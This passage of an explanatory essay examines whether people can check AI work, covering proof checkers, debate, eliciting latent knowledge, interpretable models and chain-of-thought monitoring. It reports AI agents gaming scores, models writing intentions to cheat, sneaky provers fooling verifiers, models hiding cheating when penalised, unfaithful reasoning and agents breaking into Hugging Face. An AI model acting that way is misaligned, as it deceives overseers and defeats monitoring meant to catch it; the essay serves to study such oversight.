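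People also have fewer plans than commands to approve, and each plan gives them more to judge. A developer who approves three plans a day can read each one properly, but nobody can do that with 300 commands. A reviewer may miss a bad step in a plan, and an agent may depart from the plan, so approving plans works best with an automated check on individual actions. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its automated check missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the test, and a single missed command could delete a company's database.

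Sánchez describes an existing medical example of this arrangement, an AI that screens people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist checking each result. In a trial with 900 patients, it caught 87% of cases and correctly cleared 91% of people without the disease, which met targets set in advance for the US regulator. People still chose which disease it would look for and how many errors they would accept.

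People also have to find out whether an AI is better than they are before they defer to it. Hundreds of US hospitals used a program that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before outside researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays. The program had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alarms were false. Doctors approving or dismissing one alarm at a time would not have discovered this problem, which the researchers found by comparing the alarms with what later happened to the patients.

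## Can people check what they could not have worked out?

The researchers who exposed the sepsis program did so by looking up which patients had fallen ill. They did not need to be better than the program at predicting sepsis. The third premise of the argument for delegation is that people can neither make certain decisions nor check them. Treating the two together makes it easy to overlook that people can sometimes recognize an answer they could not have found.

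### Two primes and their product

The number 8,051 is the product of two primes, which are numbers divisible only by themselves and 1. Someone looking for them by hand can try dividing 8,051 by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on, and will find the first at the 23rd prime, 83. Someone who is told that the answer is 83 × 97 can confirm it with one multiplication. Every two extra digits in the starting number mean almost ten times as many divisions, but only a slightly longer multiplication.

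RSA, the encryption that protects much of online banking, relies on a problem whose answer is hard to find but easy to check. Each user publishes a number made by multiplying two secret primes, and as Scientific American explains, anyone who could find the primes could read the messages. Researchers have tested RSA's security by trying to factor numbers from a list of challenges that dates from 1991. According to *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020), factoring an 829-bit number from the list took the equivalent of 2,700 years on a single computer core.

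AI agents helped beat that record twice in September 2026. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026) reports that Eric Lu, of the company Cognition, factored an 862-bit number using about 4,900 days of graphics-chip time, worth about $414,000. Later that month, Steve Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with help from Claude, using up to 2,048 chips, according to Freedom Bunker's *After Musk Says He Has “Heard This From A Few People”* (2026).

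The 896-bit number has 270 digits, and its two factors have 135 each. Multiplying the factors by hand takes about 18,000 single-digit multiplications, which a person could do in about 25 hours at five seconds each, plus time to add up the results. A computer needs far less than a thousandth of a second. Doing the multiplication doesn't require knowing how the factoring algorithm works or what the AI agents changed to make it run faster. *50286...78379 (130-digits)* (Gudipati, 2026) prints the larger of Lu's two factors in full on two lines.

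Outsiders can use the same gap between finding an answer and checking it to test a claim. In late November a rumor spread that an AI lab had broken RSA with 2,048-bit keys, the size in common use, and Freedom Bunker reports that Germany's cybersecurity agency was looking into it. If the rumor were true, the lab could settle the matter by factoring the 2,048-bit number on the challenge list and publishing its two prime factors, each about 309 digits long. At the end of November no lab had claimed to have factored that number.

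### What a proof checker guarantees

Most answers are harder to check than a pair of factors. A mathematical proof can run to hundreds of pages, and a mistake on any of them can ruin it. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of Kepler's conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres. Twelve referees spent four years checking it and would say only that they were 99% sure it was correct, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*. Hales then led a project to check the proof by computer, which took from 2003 to 2014.

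A proof of the Riemann hypothesis took a day to check. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero, which are closely tied to how the prime numbers are spread out. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he and Claude had worked out in about six weeks. It consists of 17 million lines of computer code in 175,187 files, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Reading it at one line every five seconds, day and night, would take 2.7 years. Xataka reports that one program checked it in 28 minutes.

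Alpöge's code is in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. A large part of Lean translates what the author writes, shortcuts included, into a very basic logical language. A much smaller part, the kernel, then checks that every step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps. Xataka compares the kernel to an auditor, who can confirm that a company's accounts balance without knowing the business.

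The day after Alpöge's release, the Lean community and the community around its shared mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof in a joint statement, which IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026) reprints in English. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, had accepted the proof. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to appear in another. Two of the checkers also have a formal proof, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof. The checkers worked on an exported copy, so malicious code hidden in the original files could not have interfered.

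Nobody has to trust Claude to accept the proof, which would be just as strong if Claude had been guessing or even trying to deceive Alpöge. So where Lean applies, it is an unusually good answer to people who worry about relying on an AI whose workings they can't follow.

### What people still have to read

Eight days before Alpöge's release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London published four questions to ask about any proof checked in Lean. Is the statement correct? Does the code compile? Does it prove exactly that statement? Does it exploit a flaw in Lean? Computers can do nearly all the work on the last three, but people who know the subject have to answer the first.

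This time that was easy, because Mathlib already contained a one-line statement of the hypothesis, which Alpöge had not written. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that put it there. In words, if the zeta function is zero at some point other than −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of that point is 1/2. But the line uses the term "zeta function", so people have to check that definition too. If someone had mistakenly defined a function that is never zero, the statement would be trivially true, and every checker would accept a proof of a few lines. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard warned of this when the proof came out, though he was already 98 or 99% certain it was right (quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*).

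The same thing can happen with software. de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes an AI that rewrote the compression program zlib in Lean and proved that, for any file smaller than a gigabyte, decompressing the compressed version gives back the original. No amount of ordinary testing could establish that. But a program that copied each file without making it smaller would satisfy the same theorem, so anyone who wants smaller files has to notice that the theorem doesn't cover size.

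A statement can also be narrower than the claim people take away from it. On November 24, OpenAI published an AI-generated proof about multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. For two grids with 1,024 rows and columns, the school method takes about 1.07 billion multiplications and Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes about 282 million, according to Xataka's *Hemos pasado 57 años buscando el 'santo grial' de las multiplicaciones*. The proof shows that any method for multiplying grids of side n needs at least half of n^(9/4) multiplications and divisions, which is about 3 million for n = 1,024. Kasanmascheff explains in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that OpenAI had already shown in October how to get as close as anyone likes to the exponent 9/4, so the two results together fix it exactly.

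This second kind of result is harder to check than a pair of factors, because nobody can confirm by trial that a better method doesn't exist. OpenAI formalized the theorem in Lean, but as the Russian report *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) points out, the Lean version covers only calculations without division, while the paper allows division. That doesn't affect the exponent, because Strassen showed in the 1970s that division doesn't help here, but a reader needs to know the field to see that. The formal version is still well worth having, since OpenAI had to withdraw three other papers in October because of a sign error, according to Xataka.

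Reading statements is much less work than reading proofs. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes an earlier OpenAI release in which anyone checking the translation into Lean has to read twelve statements instead of 249 pages.

### True but not yet understood

Alpöge admitted to publishing the argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics", according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Brian Conrad, a mathematician at Stanford, called releasing a proof one doesn't fully understand "frankly completely outrageous." Maynard was delighted that somebody had solved the problem but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing*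 (2026). The Clay Institute, which offers a million-dollar prize for solving the problem, has not decided whether to pay, and its president said the rules date from "a pre-AI era."

Mathematicians have practical reasons to want more than a certificate that a proof is correct. Ryan Williams of MIT and Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University read OpenAI's matrix proof and noticed a second major result in it. One step shows that the number of logic gates a circuit needs to check a list for repeated items grows faster than the length of the list. Researchers had been stuck on bounds of that kind since the early 1970s. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that OpenAI had not announced this result, and Zamir says it is unclear whether anyone there had noticed it.

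Understanding can also come after checking. In 2020 the Fields medalist Peter Scholze challenged Lean users to verify a theorem of his that he still had some doubts about. Johan Commelin's team verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it, according to slides from Lean (2026). Scholze described Lean as an assistant for navigating the "thick jungle" of the proof. In October OpenAI announced an AI proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, and researchers who analyzed it found many familiar ideas. Judging by a first look, the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating doubts that the same will be true of Alpöge's proof, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*.

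STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now requires authors to understand the work they submit. Its committee explains in *Explaining the New Policies* that with AI, people can make progress on important open problems, or even solve them, without understanding the problem or why anyone studied it. Such authors could not answer basic questions after a talk. The committee also feared that it would not have time to discuss all the papers. The two previous conferences drew about 800 submissions each, and STOC's public list for 2027 has 1,665.

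STOC's 2027 rules still let authors use AI, and let reviewers use it to help validate proofs, but they require every listed author to be human and responsible for the paper, and limit each author to five papers. Each paper also needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the main ideas and difficulties. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, AI may help with the slides but may not present, and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. Someone who spent two months studying an AI's proof could do very well, because the video doesn't have to show that the author found the proof. The committee calls the rules experiments, so it is too early to say whether they will work.

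Russell Impagliazzo, who helped propose a well-known hypothesis that OpenAI and Anthropic say their models have disproved, is gloomier. In an AFP interview carried in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*, he said that AI would now do most of the solving and people would verify and explain, "until next year, when AI progresses further."

### Two AIs and a judge

No one can state "this is the right treatment for this patient" as a theorem for Lean to check. For questions like that, researchers work on *scalable oversight*, methods people can use, usually with AI help, to judge work they could not judge unaided. The best-known method is debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018).

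Two AI systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements that support their own answer or attack the other one. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and the developers train both systems to win. Irving and his co-authors hope that lying is harder than exposing a lie, so that honest answers win.

Suppose an AI reports that a company's 1,048,576 invoices add up to $50,000,100. The true total is $50,000,000, because the AI has read one $40 invoice as $140. A second AI objects, so the first must give a subtotal for each half of the invoices. The two subtotals have to add up to its total, so at least one is wrong. The second AI points to that half, the first splits it in two and gives new subtotals, and they repeat this until one invoice is left, after 20 steps. The judge looks at it and sees that it is for $40, not $140. The judge has checked 20 short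 additions and one invoice instead of more than a million invoices. If the first AI had been right, it could have given correct subtotals throughout, and the second AI's objection would have led to an invoice that matched.

The judge can rely on this only if the second AI knows at every step which half contains the error. If it knew only that the total disagreed with the bank statement, it would have to guess. Its chance of guessing right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million, so the AI with the wrong total would almost certainly win.

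Irving and his co-authors describe the gain in terms of complexity theory, which sorts problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them. Their judge can do only fast calculations, in which the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. A single AI that supplies evidence can still convince this judge of the right answer to any problem in the class NP, such as factoring, where every "yes" comes with evidence that is quick to check. Debate extends this to PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a similarly limited amount of memory, however long it takes.

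An example is the question of whether the first player can force a win in a board game of limited length. A single winning sequence of moves doesn't prove it, because the opponent could have replied differently, and a list of answers to every reply may be too long to read. In a debate, each AI plays one side and the judge checks who won. The theorem assumes that both AIs always find their best move, which nobody can guarantee for a real system.

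Beth Barnes and Christiano found that this weakness mattered in practice when they ran debates between people. In 2020 they described how a dishonest debater could build a long argument that the honest one knew was wrong but could not fault at any particular step. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras, changes the rules so that one AI breaks its claim into parts and the other assigns each part a probability, and no longer has to locate the error. The paper's guarantee holds only for arguments that don't depend on tiny differences in those probabilities, and many real arguments might depend on them.

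### Experiments with weaker judges

Debate has helped judges most when the debaters could see something the judge could not. In an experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024), judges answered questions about a story that only the AI debaters had read, and the debaters could support their claims with verified quotations. Human judges got 88% right, compared with 60% for people who saw neither the story nor a debate. But the judges could have answered the questions themselves by reading the story. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) found mixed results when the judge was an AI that could see all the material but was weaker than the debaters.

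Salman Rahman and colleagues (2025) chose a harder subject, disputed claims about COVID-19, on which the judges already had strong opinions. Judges were about 10% more accurate after hearing two AIs argue than after hearing one AI adviser. The gain was about 15% for judges with mainstream beliefs but 5% for skeptics, who had the most to learn.

*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Joshua Engels and colleagues, measured how well oversight works as the gap in ability grows. Weaker AI models tried to oversee stronger ones in four games, and the researchers rated the models on the Elo scale that chess players use. At a gap of 400 points, where the stronger chess player would expect to take about 91% of the points, the overseers won 52% of the time at debate. They won 14% of the time at Mafia, a party game about spotting liars, 10% when looking for a flaw planted in a program, and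 9% in a war game. Debate did best by a wide margin, but it still failed about half the time, which is too often to rely on it alone.

Other researchers have a weak supervisor train a strong model, hoping the strong model will surpass it. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) had a model about as capable as GPT-2 label examples, with many mistakes, and trained GPT-4 on the labels. They measured how far GPT-4 rose from the weak model's score toward the score it would have reached with correct labels. If those two scores were 60 and 90, a score of 84 would recover 80% of the gap. Their best method recovered close to 80% on language tasks but did much worse at predicting which chatbot answers people prefer.

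Anthropic gave the same problem to a team of Claude agents in 2026. Two of its researchers had spent a week on it with small models and recovered 23% of the gap, while the agents recovered 97%. The agents' best method made no significant difference when Anthropic tried it on one of its full-size models. The agents had also looked for ways to raise their score without solving the problem. Anthropic could detect both problems because it had the correct answers, as did the researchers in all of these experiments. Someone who needed scalable oversight for a real decision would not have those answers to check against.

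### The vault and the camera

Checking a decision by its results is less useful when the results come late. A company can compare a sales forecast with sales three months later, but a government that lets an AI redesign its schools may wait 15 years to see how the pupils do, and by then it will have replaced the AI several times. Some outcomes can't be undone, so even a good check afterward comes too late for the people affected. For other outcomes, people disagree about what counts as success. Two citizens could agree on every forecast about a new immigration policy and still disagree about whether it had worked.

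An AI may also know something important and not report it. Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu (2021) illustrate this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* with an AI that runs a vault to protect a diamond. People watch the vault through a camera. If a thief took the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens, the screen would look normal even though the AI had information that the diamond was gone.

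People could train the AI to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", but they can mark its answers only when they know the truth themselves. A system that answers with what it knows would get full marks, but so would one that predicts what a person looking at the screen would believe. Their answers differ only when something has fooled the person, which is when the answer matters. Christiano and his co-authors considered many training methods that might produce the honest system and found a way each could fail. Debate might help, since a second AI that knew about the theft could win by pointing it out, but the judge would still need some way to confirm the claim, such as opening the vault.

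People disagree about how many important decisions are like this. A pessimist can point to war, where nobody can run the same crisis twice, or to economic policy, where experts still argue about the causes of recessions decades later. AI's recent successes have come largely in areas where a computer can score the answer. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that AI could prove the Riemann hypothesis and still struggle with less abstract work, such as planning a wedding. If so, the best evidence that people can check AI comes from an unusual kind of work.

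People can probably check most of what governments and companies decide in an ordinary year by breaking large decisions into smaller questions. A finance ministry considering a new tax can verify the AI's arithmetic, see how well the AI would have predicted the effects of past taxes, and try the tax in one region first. Who ought to pay more is a question of aims, which a proof checker cannot settle. But some of the most dangerous decisions depend on questions of fact that nobody can test beforehand, such as whether a rival country will back down if its neighbor mobilizes.

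Even there, the third premise supports the argument less than it seems to. People need evidence that an AI decides better before they defer to it, and if it has no record on similar decisions, their inability to check its answer is a reason to hesitate. Even a perfect record is limited evidence, because in the vault, an AI that only told people what they would believe would have one as long as nobody had yet tampered with the camera. This weakens the likeliest reply, which is that an AI that has been right about everything people could check deserves trust on the rest, much as patients trust a doctor who has treated them well for years.

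## Could AI be built so that people can follow its decisions?

The AI guarding the diamond would be much less worrying if people could read how it arrived at its answers and see whether it knew about the picture in front of the camera. Many of today's systems are hard to follow because somebody chose an opaque kind of model or kept the model secret, though Yampolskiy may be right that nobody will ever fully explain some decisions of advanced AI.

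### Rudin's case for simple models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that policymakers should not accept black boxes for decisions such as bail unless someone has seriously tried to build an *interpretable* model. Rudin calls a model a black box if it is secret or too complicated for anyone to understand. An interpretable model has a form, such as a short list of rules, that lets a person see how it gets from the facts to a prediction.

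Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 pieces of information, and the company that sells it keeps the formula secret. An algorithm called CORELS produced a much shorter rule using records from Broward County, Florida. The rule predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On the Florida data, this rule was about as accurate as COMPAS.

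CORELS looks for the list of rules that minimizes

share of past cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, a fourth rule has to reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point to be worth adding. Searching through all the possible lists could take longer than anyone has, but CORELS rules out most of them mathematically and solved the Florida problem in under a minute.

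The short rule isn't obviously fair. Judges may well object to predicting an arrest for every 18-year-old man, including those with no record, but they can raise that objection because they can read the rule. A short rule also needs fewer entries, so clerical mistakes are less likely. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

COMPAS may not even be complicated. Rudin thinks, judging by its documentation, that people could read the formula if the company published it.

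Many developers prefer to keep the black box and build a second, much simpler model to explain it. As Rao proved, the two will sometimes disagree, and Rudin points out that if they agree 90% of the time, the explanations are wrong for one person in ten. The second model may also use different facts to reach the same predictions. The news organization ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and alleged that COMPAS depended on race. Race is correlated with age and criminal history in these data, so Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS depends on race only through those correlations.

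### Why a simple model can be as accurate

Rudin's explanation is that a dataset often allows a great many models of nearly equal accuracy. Researchers call these the *Rashomon set*, after a Japanese film in which four people give different accounts of the same murder. If f* is the best model of some type, the set contains every model f for which

loss(f) ≤ loss(f*) + ε

where the loss measures how badly a model predicts and ε is how much worse than the best a user will accept.

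A large set of models probably includes some simple ones. Models can be represented as points, with similar models close together. If every complicated model has a simple one within a distance δ, any ball of radius δ that fits inside the set must contain a simple model, and ten such balls that don't overlap must contain at least ten simple models.

When outcomes are noisy, more models tend to predict them about equally well. Whether someone repays a loan, for example, depends partly on illnesses and layoffs that nobody could have predicted from the application. Many different models can capture the predictable part, and a very complicated one may just fit coincidences in the old records.

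*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compares several models on loan data that the credit-scoring company FICO released for a competition. The data contain 23 facts about each applicant. The organizers told entrants to build a black box and explain it afterward, because they didn't expect anyone to find an accurate model that people could read.

| Model | Correct predictions of default |
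|---|---|
| Random forest (many decision trees combined) | 69.7% |
| Neural network with 8 layers | 72.2% |
| Boosted trees (trees that correct one another's errors) | 72.3% |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% |
| Two-layer additive model (interpretable) | 73.8% |

The results varied by about two points from one test to another, so the order means little. A single decision tree that sorts applicants into seven groups, and is small enough to fit on an index card, also got about 72% right. The lender in the earlier example might have done as well with such a tree as with its network of 7 billion weights.

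The models reached similar accuracy in different ways. Scrambling one input, an outside estimate of the applicant's risk, raised the boosted trees' loss by 18% but the additive model's by only 1%. The reason an applicant gets for a rejection may therefore depend on which of several similarly accurate models the lender picked.

Until recently, nobody could list all the good models of even a simple type, such as decision trees. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) calculates that ten yes-or-no facts allow more than 9 × 10^20 possible trees of at most four levels. Its method rules out large groups of trees by proving that they contain no good ones, then stores the good trees that remain. Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, find almost all the good trees with far less time and memory. A hospital could ask its doctors to choose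 the tree from this set that makes the most medical sense, without giving up accuracy.

### Recent tests

*Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven interpretable additive models with seven common alternatives on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Since then, a new kind of opaque model has taken the lead in accuracy. Developers train a network on a huge number of tables, and it can then make predictions from a new table without further training.

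*TabAbax* (2026), a technical report on one of these networks, gives rankings from October 2026 based on 142 datasets. Such networks took the top ten places, and the best linear model came 37th out of 41. The leader was 521 Elo points ahead of the linear model, so it would be expected to beat it on about 95% of datasets. Elo ratings ignore the size of wins, but the linear model also fell short of the best result on each dataset by an average of 29%, compared with 8% for the leader. This weakens the case for the simplest models, though other models that people can read perform much better than linear ones.

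In a medical study from September 2026, an interpretable model performed almost as well as the best opaque one. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, tested how well ten models could use survey answers from 442,067 Americans to identify people who had already had a heart attack. Given one random person who had had a heart attack and one who had not, the interpretable model gave the first a higher score 84.3% of the time. The best opaque model, a pretrained network, did so 84.4% of the time. The interpretable model scored 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while the network took 19 minutes.

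The choice of facts mattered much more than the choice of model. Earlier studies had reported about 89%, but their models used a past diagnosis of heart disease and whether the person had received a chest scan, both of which often follow a heart attack. Removing those two facts lowered every model's score by about five points.

The interpretable model adds up a separate score for each fact and for some pairs of facts, and people can plot each score on a graph. The graphs helped the researchers investigate why the model, at the threshold they had set, caught 89% of men's heart attacks but only 75% of women's. Sex affected the score partly through its interaction with age, general health and smoking. The researchers reduced the gap to about one percentage point by editing the graphs and adjusting the starting score for each sex. Separate thresholds for men and women worked just as well, even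 with an opaque model, so fixing the unfairness didn't require a model that people could read.

The pretrained networks in this study were older than the October leaders, and results for heart attacks may not carry over to other problems. An organization can check whether they hold for its own problem by building both an interpretable model and a black box. Rudin proposed requiring anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. A stricter version would ban the black box if an interpretable model performed equally well.

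Building an interpretable model takes work. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to produce the simplest models took significantly longer to train. Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, the extra work costs less than using a flawed model. On a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, changing the algorithm altered performance by at most 1%, while models the team could understand helped them find mistakes in the data.

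### Images and long plans

The argument for simple models is strongest when each input means something by itself, as a person's age does. A single pixel doesn't, so people would learn little from a decision tree that branches on whether pixel 4,017 is dark.

Rudin's colleagues tried a different kind of interpretability for images, with a network that identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photo with parts of photos it was trained on. It might match the head and throat to those of a clay-colored sparrow, then add up the similarities. The network was about as accurate as the ordinary one they had started from. A birdwatcher could see if it was matching a branch instead of the bird. But the network also learned how to measure similarity, so the birdwatcher still couldn't see why it scored two throats as similar.

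Nobody has found a short list of rules that can plan a software project or answer questions about any subject. Large language models can do both, but their networks are far too large for anyone to follow directly. Many of them do write out intermediate steps before they answer.

### Written or hidden reasoning

These steps are called a *chain of thought*. In July 2025, about 40 researchers, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, described reading it as a rare chance to oversee AI. Their paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), points out that models planning to cheat on a test often write something like "Let's hack". A second program can read the text as it appears and flag lines like this for a person.

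Language models of the usual design need to write out intermediate steps on hard problems, much as a person needs paper for long division. The model produces one word or part of a word at a time, and for each one, information passes through a fixed number of layers in one direction. A result from the last layer can return to the first only as text that the model reads on the next pass. A calculation with more steps in a row than the model has layers must therefore be partly written out.

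This design doesn't guarantee that people can understand the text. Models write understandable English mainly because they learned from human writing. Korbak and colleagues worry that this could change as developers train models more heavily on whether the final answer is right, since that rewards any notation that leads to right answers, even if people can't read it. Developers could also make the text unreliable by rewarding reasoning that looks good, because the model might learn to write acceptable reasoning and do something else.

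Developers could also build models that reason without text. In *latent reasoning*, a model feeds its internal numbers back into itself without first turning them into words. This could make it faster and more capable, but people would have no written reasoning to read. Korbak and colleagues advise developers to measure how well people or programs can monitor a model's reasoning, publish the results, and consider them when deciding what to train and release. If a model becomes harder to monitor during training, for example, the developer might go back to an earlier version.

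### Where the leading developers stand

By autumn 2026, the written reasoning of leading models had become less useful to monitors. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that OpenAI found "a substantial decrease" in how well it could monitor GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September. OpenAI also said that Astra could do many more tasks without writing out its reasoning. Google DeepMind called Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its earlier models, though it still found the text legible and informative. Anthropic has raised similar concerns, especially about its most powerful models.

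Press reports suggested that Astra passes information through some of its layers repeatedly, but OpenAI has not clearly confirmed this. Doing so would let Astra do more reasoning before it writes anything. Astra still writes out reasoning, and nobody has confirmed that any leading model reasons entirely in hidden states.

Davies and Bearman list five conditions for successful monitoring. The model must need to write its reasoning down, people must be able to read it, and it must match what the model actually computed. The monitor must also catch harmful behavior, and catch more of it than it would from the model's actions alone. No leading developer reports on all five conditions, although at least one has reported on each condition. OpenAI's openness about Astra drew a lot of criticism, but the company released the model anyway.

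Monitoring can matter a lot in practice. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in July 2026, the company said that its system for monitoring their reasoning, which wasn't running at the time, would probably have caught them.

The third condition, that the text accurately reflects the process, is the hardest to test. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39%. Both models are now old, and using a hint takes so little reasoning that a model doesn't need to write any of it down. A model would probably write down more of a complicated plan, but as models learn to do more without writing, fewer plans will require it.

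Researchers can also measure whether a model's written reasoning is easy to follow. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) does this by having another language model rate it. A high rating is useful, but a made-up account of the reasoning could also be easy to follow.

### What legibility costs

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, OpenAI researchers Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that training a model only to get the right answer to school math problems made its solutions harder to follow. OpenAI reported in its announcement of the work that people with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes when they checked these solutions.

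The researchers then trained the model against a smaller one, the *verifier*, which judged whether each solution was correct. In its "helpful" role, the large model earned rewards for correct solutions that the verifier accepted. In its "sneaky" role, it earned rewards for wrong solutions that the verifier accepted, which gave the verifier practice at catching convincing errors. Over several rounds, people also became better at checking the helpful solutions. But the model's accuracy improved only about half as much as it did when trained for correct answers alone.

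As training went on, people became worse at judging the sneaky solutions. A developer who rewards a model for convincing people may therefore get either clear proofs or persuasive mistakes, depending on whether anything else checks that the answers are right.

Since then, researchers have shifted their attention from finished solutions to the reasoning behind them. Davies and Bearman note that penalizing a model for writing about cheating can teach it to hide the intention and cheat anyway, which may make monitoring harder. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) instead proposes further training to make the reasoning easier to monitor. It is still unclear how much capability developers would have to give up for readable reasoning in the strongest models.

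### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

People may also be able to learn some of what an AI has learned. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, became far better at chess than any human by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to extract new ideas from AlphaZero and teach them to four top grandmasters.

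The researchers searched AlphaZero's internal numbers for patterns that corresponded to concepts in its play. They kept a concept only if another AI could learn it from examples and if it seemed to be missing from human games. They then picked chess positions to illustrate each concept. The grandmasters first chose moves in some of these positions, then studied what AlphaZero would have played, and finally tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than they had at the start.

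The grandmasters learned AlphaZero's ideas from examples, as chess players usually do, and could then use them without the machine. They didn't need a complete account of its network. This is good evidence that people can learn ideas that are beyond current human knowledge.

Only four players took part, however, and some of their improvement may have come from practice with this kind of puzzle. The researchers conclude that AlphaZero's knowledge is "ultimately not beyond human grasp", but they had excluded the concepts that another AI couldn't learn, so the experiment can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn.

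Chess is also an unusually good subject for such lessons. The whole position is visible, the rules never change, and a player can quickly test a new idea in another game. The grandmasters had also spent most of their lives on chess, which prepared them to understand what they were taught. An AI that recommends a change in interest rates might rely on a pattern across thousands of prices, and a central banker who studied that pattern for a year would have few chances to test it. Because teaching takes time, it might help officials judge future recommendations, but it wouldn't help with one they have to approve the same day.

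The method seems most promising in fields that already have experts who can practice on many similar cases, such as radiology. A radiologist who learned to recognize the patterns the AI uses could check its work and would depend on it less.

### Do human judges explain themselves any better?

Some lawyers argue that people have a right to a human decision in court because modern AI is *necessarily* opaque. In *Hardwiring Hercules?*, the law professor Courtney Cox (2026) sets out the strongest form of this argument. Under it, courts owe a losing party reasons that both justify the decision and actually produced it, which Cox calls an *aligned explanation*.

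A machine could fail to justify a decision in two ways. Its rules may be too numerous and interdependent for anyone to work out what produced the decision. Or people may be able to see the rule but not why it should count. Suppose a model finds that applicants who fill in forms in capital letters repay fewer loans. The lender can state that rule exactly and still be unable to justify it. Adding a second model to explain the first doesn't help, because the two won't always agree. According to the argument, developers must therefore choose between a system simple enough to explain and one sophisticated enough to judge cases.

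Cox takes no position on whether machines are stuck with this choice, but argues that good human judges don't give aligned explanations either. In a hypothetical case, a woman sees an empty self-driving car heading for a crowd and hacks it to make it swerve. It hits a cyclist, who sues her. The judge is evenly torn between two legal theories. Under one, saving the crowd is a complete defense. Under the other, the woman must pay because she used the cyclist merely as a means of saving others.

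Both theories treat ruling for the wrong reasons as a serious wrong. If the judge wrote that he was torn and explained how he decided, the opinion would be wrong on either theory. So he should pick a side and give that side's reasons as if he had no doubts. The opinion may fully justify the result, but it leaves out how he reached it. This is true even if the judge is unbiased, honest and aware of his own motives.

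Cox's argument undercuts the claim that people deserve human judges because only humans can give aligned explanations, but it doesn't make an opaque machine acceptable. A litigant who thinks the law was misread can appeal against the reasons in the opinion, whatever the judge was actually thinking. A litigant who suspects the judge was prejudiced gets little help from a well-written opinion, and would get no more from a fluent explanation by an AI. But if the court used a machine, an investigator could rerun the case as many times as necessary with only the litigant's race changed. That test wouldn't work on a judge, who would remember the first hearing.

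## Does competition take the choice away?

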